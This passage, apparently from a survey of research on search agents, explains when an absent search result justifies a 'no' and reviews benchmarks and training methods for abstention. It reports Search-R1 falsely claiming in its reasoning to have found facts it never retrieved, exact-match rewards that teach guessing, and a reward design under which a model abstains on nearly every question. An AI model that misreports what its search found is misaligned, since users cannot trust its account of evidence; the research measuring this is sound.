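Contrary evidence justifies a no only if the two facts exclude each other. When Cheng and colleagues' agent sees an object in one place, it doesn't infer that the object is absent from another, because the simulation can list the same object under two names for the same location. Such evidence can also go out of date. A 2015 article stating that Leonardo DiCaprio had never won an Oscar was correct then, but he won one in 2016.

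The other way to justify a no is to prove that the thing is impossible. Nobody has to search for the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that any finite list of primes leaves at least one out. Such a proof doesn't depend on how good a search was, but it covers only the exact claim proved. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. A marked ruler makes this possible, so an agent that simply tells a user "you can't trisect an angle" is claiming more than the proof shows.

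Outside mathematics, a claim that something is impossible usually depends on facts that could be wrong. If Holtby was born in 1931, no quartet of hers premiered in 1912. That conclusion is only as reliable as the birth date, and the agent might have found a different Holtby's.

### Which conclusions each route supports

A not-found report needs none of these routes, only an accurate account of the search. The stronger claims need more.

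| Route | No-such-entity claim | False-premise claim | No-answer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete source | Yes, if it lists every entity of that kind | Yes, if it covers what the question assumes | Only that nobody has published the answer, and only if it covers all relevant publications |
| Contrary evidence | Yes, if it rules out the entity | Yes, if it contradicts the assumption | Yes, if a specialist reports that the answer is lost, for example |
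| Proof of impossibility | Yes | Yes | Only if it shows that the question can't have an answer on the stated terms |

Proofs that a sound question has no answer are rare, but some exist. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it, assuming the axioms are consistent. An agent asked whether those axioms settle the hypothesis can therefore say that they don't, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has found a proof yet.

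### If no source is ever quite complete

A critic could object that the rule is useless in practice because real registers contain errors and take time to update. Razniewski and colleagues themselves conclude that general knowledge bases will always be incomplete. The documents behind them have gaps, some records exist only on paper, and the programs that extract facts from text miss some.

Registers differ in how much they can miss. Sometimes registration is part of what makes the fact true. Razniewski and colleagues mention universities, where a person becomes a student by formally enrolling. Someone who isn't in the enrolment records has very probably not enrolled, even if they attend classes. A catalogue of music only describes what composers have done, so it could miss a quartet that Holtby wrote without telling its editors.

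For an imperfect register, the rule gives a high probability rather than proof. Suppose a catalogue lists 99% of the works in its scope and the agent reads it without error. By the formula for failed searches, finding no entry lowers the agent's belief that a work exists from 50% to about 1%, which is enough for most purposes. If the agent began at 90%, perhaps because the user had quoted from the quartet's score, its belief falls only to about 8%. The agent should then check whether the catalogue is wrong before it contradicts the user.

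Delays are easier to handle than errors, because the agent can narrow the scope to a period that the source has finished covering. Razniewski and colleagues describe dated completeness statements, such as that a list of Nobel laureates is complete until 2023. How long such a statement stays useful depends on the subject. A list of Einstein's own publications that was complete in 2018 is probably still complete, but a list of books about him is not. Golden and colleagues' softbot dealt with this by giving its beliefs expiry times, including beliefs about where its information was complete.

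An error within the period a register covers is harder to notice. If a clerk has entered the composer Holtby as "Holtley", an exact search for "Holtby" will find nothing, however up to date the register is. The agent can try other spellings or look for the work in a register that someone else compiled independently, since one copied from the first would repeat the mistake.

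## Experiments that vary only how complete the source is

To apply the rule for complete sources, a search agent has to work out from ordinary prose what a source covers. Min and colleagues built a test of this skill called CROWN-QA, short for Completeness Reasoning Over What is Not in Question Answering. Each example gives a language model a question and evidence that doesn't mention what the question asks about. The model has to answer "certified negative" if the evidence justifies a "no", and "unknown" otherwise.

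### Same question, same facts, different coverage

The core of the test is 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and list of facts, and they differ only in how the text describes the list's coverage.

In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025, a fictional conference, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both members list the same three titles, and none contains the phrase. In one member the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct label is certified negative. In the other they come from the "highlights digest", which could easily leave papers out, so the correct label is unknown.

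A model that gives the same answer every time gets half the examples right, but never both members of a pair. Min and colleagues therefore report the share of pairs in which a model labels both members correctly. Guessing at random on each example would score about 25%.

Half of the 2,500 pairs compare a complete source with a partial one, like the keyword-search hits in the earlier "calibrated retrieval" example. The other half compare a complete source with one that is complete for the wrong scope, like the main-track index in that example.

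The pairs cover student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal and policy rules, and proceedings and catalogues. If every complete source came with the words "this is the complete list", a model could succeed by spotting the word "complete". Min and colleagues therefore used four ways to convey how complete a source was.

| How the text conveys coverage | Illustration |
|---|---|
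| States it outright | "This is the complete list" |
| Paraphrases it | "The official registry of all X" |
| Implies it by the type of source | "Master index" or "highlights digest" |
| Adds a distraction | A prominent mention of a complete source, which doesn't establish that the listed facts cover the question |

### Results without the rule

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, whose weights anyone can download, and Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through Anthropic's API. In the plainest prompt, they told the model to decide whether the absence justified a negative answer, but not what would justify one.

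| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both members right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Over-closure here is the share of "unknown" examples that a model labelled negative, and under-closure is the share of "certified negative" examples that it labelled unknown. All three models over-closed more than they under-closed. Gemma almost never under-closed, but only because it answered "no" about seven times in eight. It got slightly fewer pairs right than guessing by coin flip would.

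Partial sources misled the models more often than sources with the wrong scope. Haiku answered "no" to both members in 67.9% of the pairs with a partial source, but in only 13.3% of those with a wrong-scope source. The other two models had similar gaps. One possible reason is that a scope mismatch is visible in the wording, such as "all tracks" in the question and "main track" in the evidence, while a partial source may contain no such clue.

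### When the type of source is the only clue

Another prompt stated the rule and told the model to reason step by step. This helped a great deal, but not in every case. The table covers only the pairs with a partial source. Each cell gives the share the model got right with the plainest prompt, then with the rule and reasoning.

| Coverage | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 45.4% → 94.9% | 38.0% → 100% | 3.8% → 99.4% |
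| Paraphrased | 36.7% → 97.1% | 30.4% → 99.4% | 0% → 99.4% |
| Implied by the type of source | 12.5% → 8.7% | 9.3% → 15.1% | 0% → 6.4% |
| With a distraction | 17.3% → 33.3% | 26.6% → 75.6% | 4.5% → 61.5% |

With that help, the models were nearly perfect when the text explicitly described its coverage, but they still failed on more than 80% of pairs when they had to infer the coverage from the type of source.

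Nearly all of these failures were on the partial source. Across the four main prompts, the models labelled the complete source correctly in 82.4% to 100% of cases, but the partial one in only 0% to 27.9%. They treated a highlights digest much as they treated a master index. Three further prompts raised the highest accuracy on the partial source to 57.7%, which Qwen reached after reviewing its own answers. But Qwen then labelled the complete source correctly in only 53.8% of cases, and both sources correctly in 14.4% of pairs.

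The implied cases use four phrases to signal a complete source ("system of record", "master index", "canonical register" and "definitive index") and four to signal a partial one ("activity feed", "update bulletin", "highlights digest" and "briefing summary"). Under the main prompts, no model recognised any of the partial phrases more than 31.6% of the time, so no single phrase explains the low recognition. Still, eight phrases in the same sentence frame are a narrow sample of how real sources are described.

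This is probably the most important result in the study for a search agent, because most lists on the web come with no statement of what they leave out. Maren Holtby's website might have a page headed "Selected works" or one headed "Catalogue of works". An agent that treats both as complete will deny that her second quartet exists if either page omits it.

### What instructions change

Each cell below gives over-closure and then under-closure, this time across all 2,500 pairs.

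| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| The rule, and "unknown" when unsure | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| The rule, then a review of the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors rather than removing them. The clearest case is Qwen. Once it had the rule, telling it to answer "unknown" when unsure cut its over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. The share of pairs it got right fell from 60.0% to 56.6%, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling the sources apart.

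That conclusion is too strong for the other results, though. The same instruction cut Gemma's over-closure by 13.6 percentage points and added only 1.4 points of under-closure. Compared with the plainest prompt, the rule with reasoning also raised the share of pairs with both members right for every model, from 42.8% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 47.6% to 79.8% for Haiku, and from 23.2% to 70.9% for Gemma. So prompts removed many errors, but hardly any of those where the type of source was the only clue.

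A prompt that works for one model can also backfire on another. Asking the model to review its answers made Qwen over-close less, but it raised Gemma's over-closure from 44.6% to 51.8% on this test.

### Making the model state both scopes

Min and colleagues also had the models fill in a short form, which they call a certificate, instead of choosing a label. It has three fields:

- the scope of the question
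- what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete
- a true-or-false judgment of whether the evidence is complete for the question

A fixed rule then converts "true" to "certified negative" and "false" to "unknown". For the main-track index, a correct certificate would list the question's scope as every track of the conference and the evidence as a complete index of the main track, then end with "false".

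Qwen got 60.0% of pairs right with the rule alone and 66.1% with the form. Haiku's share rose from 67.1% to 75.8%, while Gemma's fell from 50.5% to 42.6%. The form also makes it possible to see where an error begins. For each wrong certificate, a script checked the fields in order and recorded the first wrong one.

| Model | Wrong certificates (of 5,000) | Scope of the question | Coverage of the evidence | Final judgment |
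|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| Haiku | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

Errors most often began when the model misdescribed the evidence. Gemma hardly ever drew the wrong conclusion after describing both scopes correctly. This fits the trouble with digests and bulletins, since a model that mistakes a digest for a full index will reach the wrong answer even if it applies the rule correctly. However, the fields record only what the model wrote, and Min and colleagues don't treat them as showing its internal reasoning.

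When the text contained a distracting mention of a complete source, adding step-by-step reasoning to the form lowered the share of partial-source pairs that Haiku got right from 69.6% to 42.6%. It also lowered Qwen's share but raised Gemma's.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of examples from real documents. They drew 266 from proceedings in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and 267 from drug labels in DailyMed, the US National Library of Medicine's public collection. Each set has one question and three extracts, none of which contains the phrase in question.

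| Extract | Proceedings | Drug labels | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every title in two collections | The whole Warnings and Precautions section | Certified negative |
| Too narrow | Every title in one of the two | One numbered subsection | Unknown |
| Partial | Some titles from both | The Highlights, a summary at the top of the label | Unknown |

In one set, the question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The subsection on raised blood pressure doesn't contain it, but the rest of the section is unchecked. These sets are less tightly controlled than the synthetic pairs, because the text changes along with how much of the section it covers.

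Each cell below gives the percentage of correct labels for the complete, too narrow and partial extracts, in that order.

| Model and prompt | Proceedings | Drug labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plainest prompt | 35.0 / 93.6 / 73.7 | 24.7 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7 / 99.6 / 66.5 | 94.8 / 100 / 97.4 |
| Haiku, plainest prompt | 62.8 / 63.2 / 20.3 | 86.5 / 41.2 / 18.7 |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100 / 98.1 / 27.8 | 100 / 100 / 85.0 |
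| Gemma, plainest prompt | 97.0 / 1.1 / 0.8 | 99.3 / 10.5 / 99.3 |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100 / 93.6 / 3.4 | 98.1 / 100 / 100 |

With the rule and reasoning, the models made few mistakes on the drug labels. The Highlights include a notice that they don't contain everything a prescriber needs, so the model can see they are partial. The partial lists of titles have no such notice, and Haiku and Gemma still answered "no" for most of them. The main weakness found with the synthetic pairs therefore also appears in real documents.

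Qwen mostly over-closed on the synthetic pairs, but here, with the plainest prompt, it answered "unknown" to most of the complete extracts. When given the rule without reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every extract from the proceedings. The same prompt had the opposite effect on Haiku, which recognised only 3.0% of the partial lists. An operator can't safely assume that a model that is cautious with one kind of document will be cautious with another.

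The certificate worked well for Qwen on the proceedings, where the model correctly labelled 93.2% of the complete extracts, all of the narrow ones and 91.7% of the partial ones. With the same certificate, Gemma recognised only 1.9% of the partial extracts.

### How far the results carry

Min and colleagues set the correct labels by rule and checked a sample by hand. Few readers would dispute that a highlights digest leaves the question open, but the labels for complete sources are more debatable. A careful person might answer "unknown" when the source is a "system of record" because real ones contain mistakes, and that answer would be scored as under-closing.

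Half of the synthetic examples justify a "no", but an agent on the open web will find far fewer sources that do. Suppose that one empty search in ten ends at a complete source, and that the agent has Haiku's error rates with the rule and reasoning, 12.4% over-closure and 7.8% under-closure. In 100 empty searches, it would give about nine justified "no" answers and eleven unjustified ones. Even if over-closure looks modest in the test, most of the "no" answers that users see could therefore be unjustified.

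The models also received the evidence directly instead of searching for it. An agent that searches for itself can go wrong earlier, by choosing poor queries or skipping the right page.

None of the three was a frontier model, so stronger ones may do better. *ClosureBench* tests six other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its 320 scenarios are more like small logic puzzles than prose. Each appears three times with the same facts and rules, and only the instruction for interpreting missing facts changes. The models are told to treat missing facts as all unknown, all false, or false only if they belong to a category that the prompt lists as complete.

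In 192 of the scenarios, the correct answer depends on that instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro got all three versions right in 77.4% of these, Mistral Medium 3.5 in 78.5%, and Llama 4 Scout in only 18.2%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 99.3%, so the puzzles are solvable.

The stronger models mostly erred in the opposite direction from models in CROWN-QA. When only some categories were complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro always answered "unknown" where it should have, but it answered "false" in only 62.2% of the cases where that was justified. The most likely explanation for the difference is that these prompts state which categories are complete, so a model never has to judge a source's completeness by its type. The scores therefore don't show whether a stronger model would still mistake a digest for an index.

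One extension of *ClosureBench* gives the model two sources, one complete for certain categories and one partial. This is closer to what a search agent faces when it has a catalogue and some loose web results. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in an incomplete source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, but it treated the question as open in 14.5% of the cases where a complete source justified a "no". In another extension, the list of complete categories shrinks during a conversation but still covers the question. Mistral Small wrongly went back to "unknown" in 78.7% of those conversations.

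### Noticing a gap and drawing a conclusion from it

In CROWN-QA, models learn from the prompt that something is absent. In ordinary use they have to notice the absence themselves, which is a different skill. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

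The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines, and the models did far better. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to one another, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. In support of this, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.

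A model could find every missing line and still not know whether an absence justifies a "no". The reverse also seems possible, since Llama 4 Maverick followed the instructions in *ClosureBench* almost perfectly but scored only 40.2% on AbsenceBench. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They compared the score a model gave a flawed note with the score it gave a clean copy. The flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the setup, when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

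Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. An agent that looks up one named quartet in a catalogue is already making this kind of check, so it should notice an absence fairly easily. That becomes harder when the results contain something similar, such as the premiere date of another composer's second quartet.

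## Experiments that delete the answer from the index

In the experiments so far, the researchers gave the model its evidence. To test an agent that searches for itself, they can take a question with a known answer and delete from the index every document that gives the answer. This leaves an index hole, meaning the answer still exists but no search of that index can find it.

Suppose Maren Holtby were real and her second quartet premiered in Prague. After the researchers delete every passage that mentions this, an agent asked where the quartet premiered can truthfully report that it found nothing. If it says that the quartet does not exist, that nobody has performed it, or that nobody knows where it premiered, the researchers know the claim is false and can mark it wrong without consulting an expert on music.

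Deleting the answer from the index sets the detection probability d to zero in the formula for failed searches, so an empty search should not change the agent's belief. The agent can't tell that d is zero, because the tool still returns its usual passages. Deletion also doesn't change the model, so the agent may still be able to answer from its training.

### A tool that reports its own misses

Chandradevan and colleagues deleted answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts from different articles. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the intact index and once without the articles that held the answer, usually about 30 passages. A filter also removed any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The researchers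 scanned all 266,969 passages that the search tool returned after the deletions and found the answer in none of them.

This certainty required a narrow choice of questions. The selection rules excluded questions whose answers were years or plain numbers, or were repeated in other highly ranked passages, which left only 257 of 2,837 candidates from Natural Questions. The results are therefore about facts that Wikipedia states in few places.

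The researchers then made the tool return a short refusal message instead of passages when a question had a hole. In the main test, an oracle triggered the refusals using the known holes, so the tool refused every query for those questions and no others. This separates how the agent reacts to a refusal from how hard it is to detect a miss.

The refusal in the table below is the message "No reliable results were found for this query", followed by a note that the index may lack the information. Each cell gives two percentages of hole questions, the first with the usual passages and the second with the refusal, both averaged over the two question sets.

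| Agent | Abstained | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 → 94 | 82 → 5 | 4 → 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 → 100 | 62 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 → 57 | 50 → 26 | 12 → 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 → 3 | 41 → 40 | 32 → 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 4 | 51 → 47 | 41 → 45 |
| Search-R1 | 0 → 1 | 96 → 94 | 4 → 5 |

For the first three agents together, abstention rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku was much less consistent than the other two. It abstained on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of the Natural Questions, where it still gave wrong answers slightly more often than it abstained.

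Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly reacted to the deletions. Their average abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they mostly answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the hole questions and wrong on about 43%, though the scoring compares strings and counts some correct answers as wrong. Sonnet 5.5 also ended nearly a quarter of its runs with no final answer, which is scored separately from abstention. A seventh agent, the older Sonnet 4.6, reacted a little more, and its abstention rate on HotpotQA rose from 9.0% to 21.0%.

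Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool, reacted by increasing its average number of queries from about three to about five, and then answered anyway. In 72% of these wrong runs, it claimed in its reasoning to have found something it had never seen. After four refusals and no passages, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is correct in *Hamlet*, but the agent hadn't found it out by searching, so its report of the search was false.

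### Does the wording matter, or the missing passages?

The experiment compared five forms of refusal. This table gives the percentage of hole questions on which two of the agents abstained.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Haiku, Natural Questions | Haiku, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual passages | 15.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| The usual passages under a low-confidence warning | 20.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
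| An empty list | 85.6 | 96.7 | 25.3 | 71.7 |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 83.3 | 96.0 | 25.3 | 74.0 |
| The code and an explanation | 90.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 80.3 |
| The code, the explanation and a suggestion | 94.9 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 91.7 |

Replacing the passages with an empty list, without any explanation or instruction, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on Natural Questions by 70 percentage points. Keeping the passages and adding a warning above them that they might be irrelevant raised it by only five. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from removing passages the agent would otherwise copy from, rather than from telling it that the search had failed.

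The wording made the biggest difference to Haiku on Natural Questions. The last row's suggestion was to try another query, or to answer "unknown" if the results couldn't settle the question. It raised Haiku's abstention rate there from 34.2% to 69.6%. But the experiment also counts "unknown" as a success, so some of this gain may come from Haiku following the instruction rather than judging the evidence better.

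None of these messages had much effect on Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent, had more. With the usual passages in place, adding one sentence that told the agent to answer "unknown" unless the search results contained supporting evidence raised the two models' average abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%. The same sentence had much less effect than a refusal on Haiku and the two Qwen models, raising their average from 24.4% to 32.3%. An operator would have to test which method works for a given model.

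### Detecting a miss without knowing the answer

Without an oracle, a real search tool has to use the passages, or the retriever's scores for them, to predict whether the search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several ways of detecting failure with Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the percentage for Natural Questions, then HotpotQA. The second and third columns count questions on which the tool refused at least one query.

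| Detector | Hole questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a false refusal | Abstention on hole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15.2 / 12.3 |
| Pattern of the retriever's scores | 16.0 / 37.0 | 5.4 / 7.0 | 25.7 / 25.7 |
| Second ranking model, strict setting | 25.7 / 39.3 | 4.3 / 6.0 | 29.2 / 32.0 |
| Second ranking model, looser setting | 46.3 / 61.0 | 8.2 / 11.3 | 45.1 / 45.0 |
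| Language model that judges each passage | 61.1 / 71.0 | 28.4 / 34.3 | 53.7 / 57.0 |
| Oracle | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 90.7 / 97.3 |

The language model acting as judge did best of the detectors on abstention, but it also wrongly refused about three in ten answerable questions. With this judge, Haiku's accuracy on the answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 54.0% to 45.3%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 32.0% to 24.0%.

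Even a low rate of false refusals matters if most questions are answerable. If one question in ten has no answer in the index and the tool uses the second ranking model at its strict setting, the Natural Questions figures imply about 2.6 justified refusals and 3.9 false ones per 100 questions. A refusal would then be weak evidence that the index lacks the answer, and even weaker evidence that no answer exists.

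### Searching without evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a similar deletion, but its purpose was to test whether search agents discover answers or mainly check answers they already have. The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard multi-step questions with its own library of documents, labelled by whether they support the answer. They removed all the supporting documents from the index, leaving only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

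Six models tried each question four times with this index and four times with no tools. On average, they got at least one right answer for 26.1% of the questions without tools and 6.2% with the search tool but no supporting documents. Every model did worse with the tool, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers suggest that the models search to confirm a guess, then drop it when the search doesn't confirm it. When they traced the key information in each query, they found that more than half of the queries used something that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. Chandradevan and colleagues saw signs of the same habit. Their filter caught leftover passages containing the answer more often for the Claude models than for Qwen, because Claude often searched for the answer it already suspected.

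However, the comparison between searching and not searching was uneven because the prompts differed. The prompt without tools told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default prompt with tools told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A reply with no answer was marked incorrect, so an agent that searched, found nothing and reported this would have added to the drop. The published scores don't show how often that happened. The default prompt is probably not the whole explanation, because the two Kimi models had a different search prompt and their scores also fell sharply, from 19.7% to 2.8% and from 25.5% to 2.3%.

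The result may also depend on the questions. In the tool-refusal experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the hole questions correctly from memory when they saw irrelevant passages, barely below the 39% when they saw refusals. BrowseComp questions take far more steps, and hard negatives give an agent many more chances to go wrong.

### Should the agent keep an answer it remembers?

When an agent's search fails, Chandradevan and colleagues want it to abstain, whereas *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer.

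Abstaining makes sense when the user wants to know what a particular collection contains. Someone who asks an agent about their employer's leave policy needs the employer's document, and no answer is better than one remembered from another company's policy. Memory also fails badly on recent events. The benchmark in *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on something published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

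However, when the tool refused, Opus 5.5 was right from memory on about 45% of the hole questions. An agent that always abstains would withhold all of those correct answers from a user who only wants the fact.

The agent's ability to tell its correct memories from its wrong ones matters most, and the evidence on it is discouraging. When the operator told Opus to answer only from evidence, it abstained more. Its correct answers fell from 41% to 26% of the hole questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%, so about four in five of the answers it gave up were right. A likely reason is that many wrong answers seemed to be supported by an irrelevant passage, while the right ones had no support because the researchers had deleted it. The problem isn't universal, since Sonnet 5.5 gave up more wrong answers than right ones under the same instruction.

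An agent can avoid much of this dilemma by saying where its answer comes from. It could write about Holtby's quartet, "I found nothing about the premiere in this index. I remember it as having been in Prague, but I couldn't confirm that." This accurately reports the failed search and gives the user a lead to check. The agent should also say how sure it is and, if the fact could have changed, how old its knowledge may be. It shouldn't cite a page that merely mentions Holtby, because readers would take the citation as support for the answer.

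A memory of the premiere is also some evidence that it took place, so an agent that remembers it has even less reason than usual to tell the user that the quartet doesn't exist.

Neither experiment gave credit for such a reply. In the tool-refusal study, the scored line had room for only a few words, so the scores don't show whether Sonnet and Opus told the user they were answering from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the judge checked only whether the final answer matched the reference.

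### Why training favours a guess

Reinforcement learning may explain part of this behaviour. Developers of search agents often use an exact-match reward, which gives one point if the final answer matches the reference and zero otherwise. Abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 2% chance of being right scores 0.02 points on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

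Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that allowed it to reply "ABSTAIN" and trained it on answerable questions with the recipe behind Search-R1. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

The prompt matters as well as the training. Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its usual prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, and on 36.6% with a prompt that permitted it. Chandradevan and colleagues also used the usual prompt, so Search-R1's near-total failure to abstain in their test may overstate the damage done by training. Still, a refusal that explicitly suggested answering "unknown" raised its abstention rate to only 4% or 5%.

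A high abstention rate doesn't show that an agent has noticed the missing evidence, either. When Yang and colleagues tested the same questions with and without the evidence, the models in their initial tests abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without it. The table shows why the abstention rate with the evidence intact is needed for comparison.

| Agent | Abstained, evidence deleted | Abstained, evidence intact |
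|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, with a prompt that permits abstaining | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with several copies debating the passages | 84.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after EchoSpec training | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after EchoSpec training | 52.5% | 25.0% |

The debating copies abstained on most questions whether or not the evidence was there, which makes their results in the first column look excellent. Some of the abstentions in the second column are correct, though, because these small models often fail to retrieve a document that is in the index and should then report that they didn't find it.

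### Making a wrong answer cost something

The last two rows come from a training method that Yang and colleagues designed mainly to stop agents from believing a false claim because many pages repeat it. The agent practises on altered versions of the same Wikipedia index, including some without the evidence. It first imitates worked examples of patient searching, and then reinforcement learning takes over with a reward that separates abstaining from being wrong:

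- A correct answer earns 1 point if the agent retrieved the passage that supports it, and 0.25 if it didn't.
- Abstaining earns 1 point if the researchers deleted the evidence, and 0 if they didn't.
- Any other reply loses λ points, a penalty that the researchers set at 0.1.

Suppose the agent has retrieved the supporting passage and its answer has a chance c of being right. Answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

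c > λ / (1 + λ)

When λ is zero, as under exact match, the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right. When λ is 0.1, it should answer once c exceeds about 9%, which most users would consider a very low threshold. The threshold rises to about 29% if the agent hasn't retrieved the supporting passage. It rises further when the question may be one whose evidence was deleted, because abstaining on those questions earns a full point.

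This reward also penalizes any answer given after the researchers have deleted the evidence, even the true one recalled from memory.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of the deleted-evidence questions, compared with 1.4% after exact-match training on the same questions. In the same comparison, the untrained model abstained more often, on 49.2%. Across seven ordinary question sets, 47.1% of the answers given after this training were right, compared with 37.2% after exact-match training. But the share of all questions answered correctly was slightly lower, 34.9% instead of 36.5%.

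### Rewarding abstention question by question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, leave the reward for a wrong answer at zero and pay the agent for abstaining. How much they pay depends on the question. Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. Run an agent that never abstains on each training question, and estimate s, its chance of answering correctly. Treat anything below 5% as 5%.
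2. Raise s to the power γ, a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the more capable the agent appears.
3. Set the reward for abstaining at 1 − s^γ. A correct answer still earns 1.
4. During training, lower this reward if the agent abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raise it if the agent abstains less often.

If the original agent gets a question right 30% of the time, an attempt earns 0.3 on average. With γ at 1, abstaining earns 0.7, so the agent learns to abstain. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so it learns to attempt an answer. Before the adjustment in the last step, the break-even success rate is 50% with γ at 1 and about 24% with γ at 0.2.

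The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way after it had learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. They tested it on three sets of multi-step questions, using an ordinary Wikipedia index with nothing deleted. The last column below is what remains after the first two.

| Courage factor γ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (abstaining earns nothing) | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
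| 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

At γ = 0.2, the setting the researchers prefer, the agent gave 15.7 fewer wrong answers and 2.3 fewer right ones per 100 questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. Raising γ from 0.2 to 1 made the agent more cautious, but the trade-off was worse, removing another 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and another 7.1 right ones. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

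Simpler rewards worked less well. When the researchers trained a model that had no worked examples to imitate and gave it a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Abstaining takes one step and always earns the reward, while a correct answer takes several searches that a model early in training often gets wrong. The model that had imitated successful searches kept trying to answer. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it got 48.8% of the questions right, four points below its result with the question-by-question reward at γ = 0.2.

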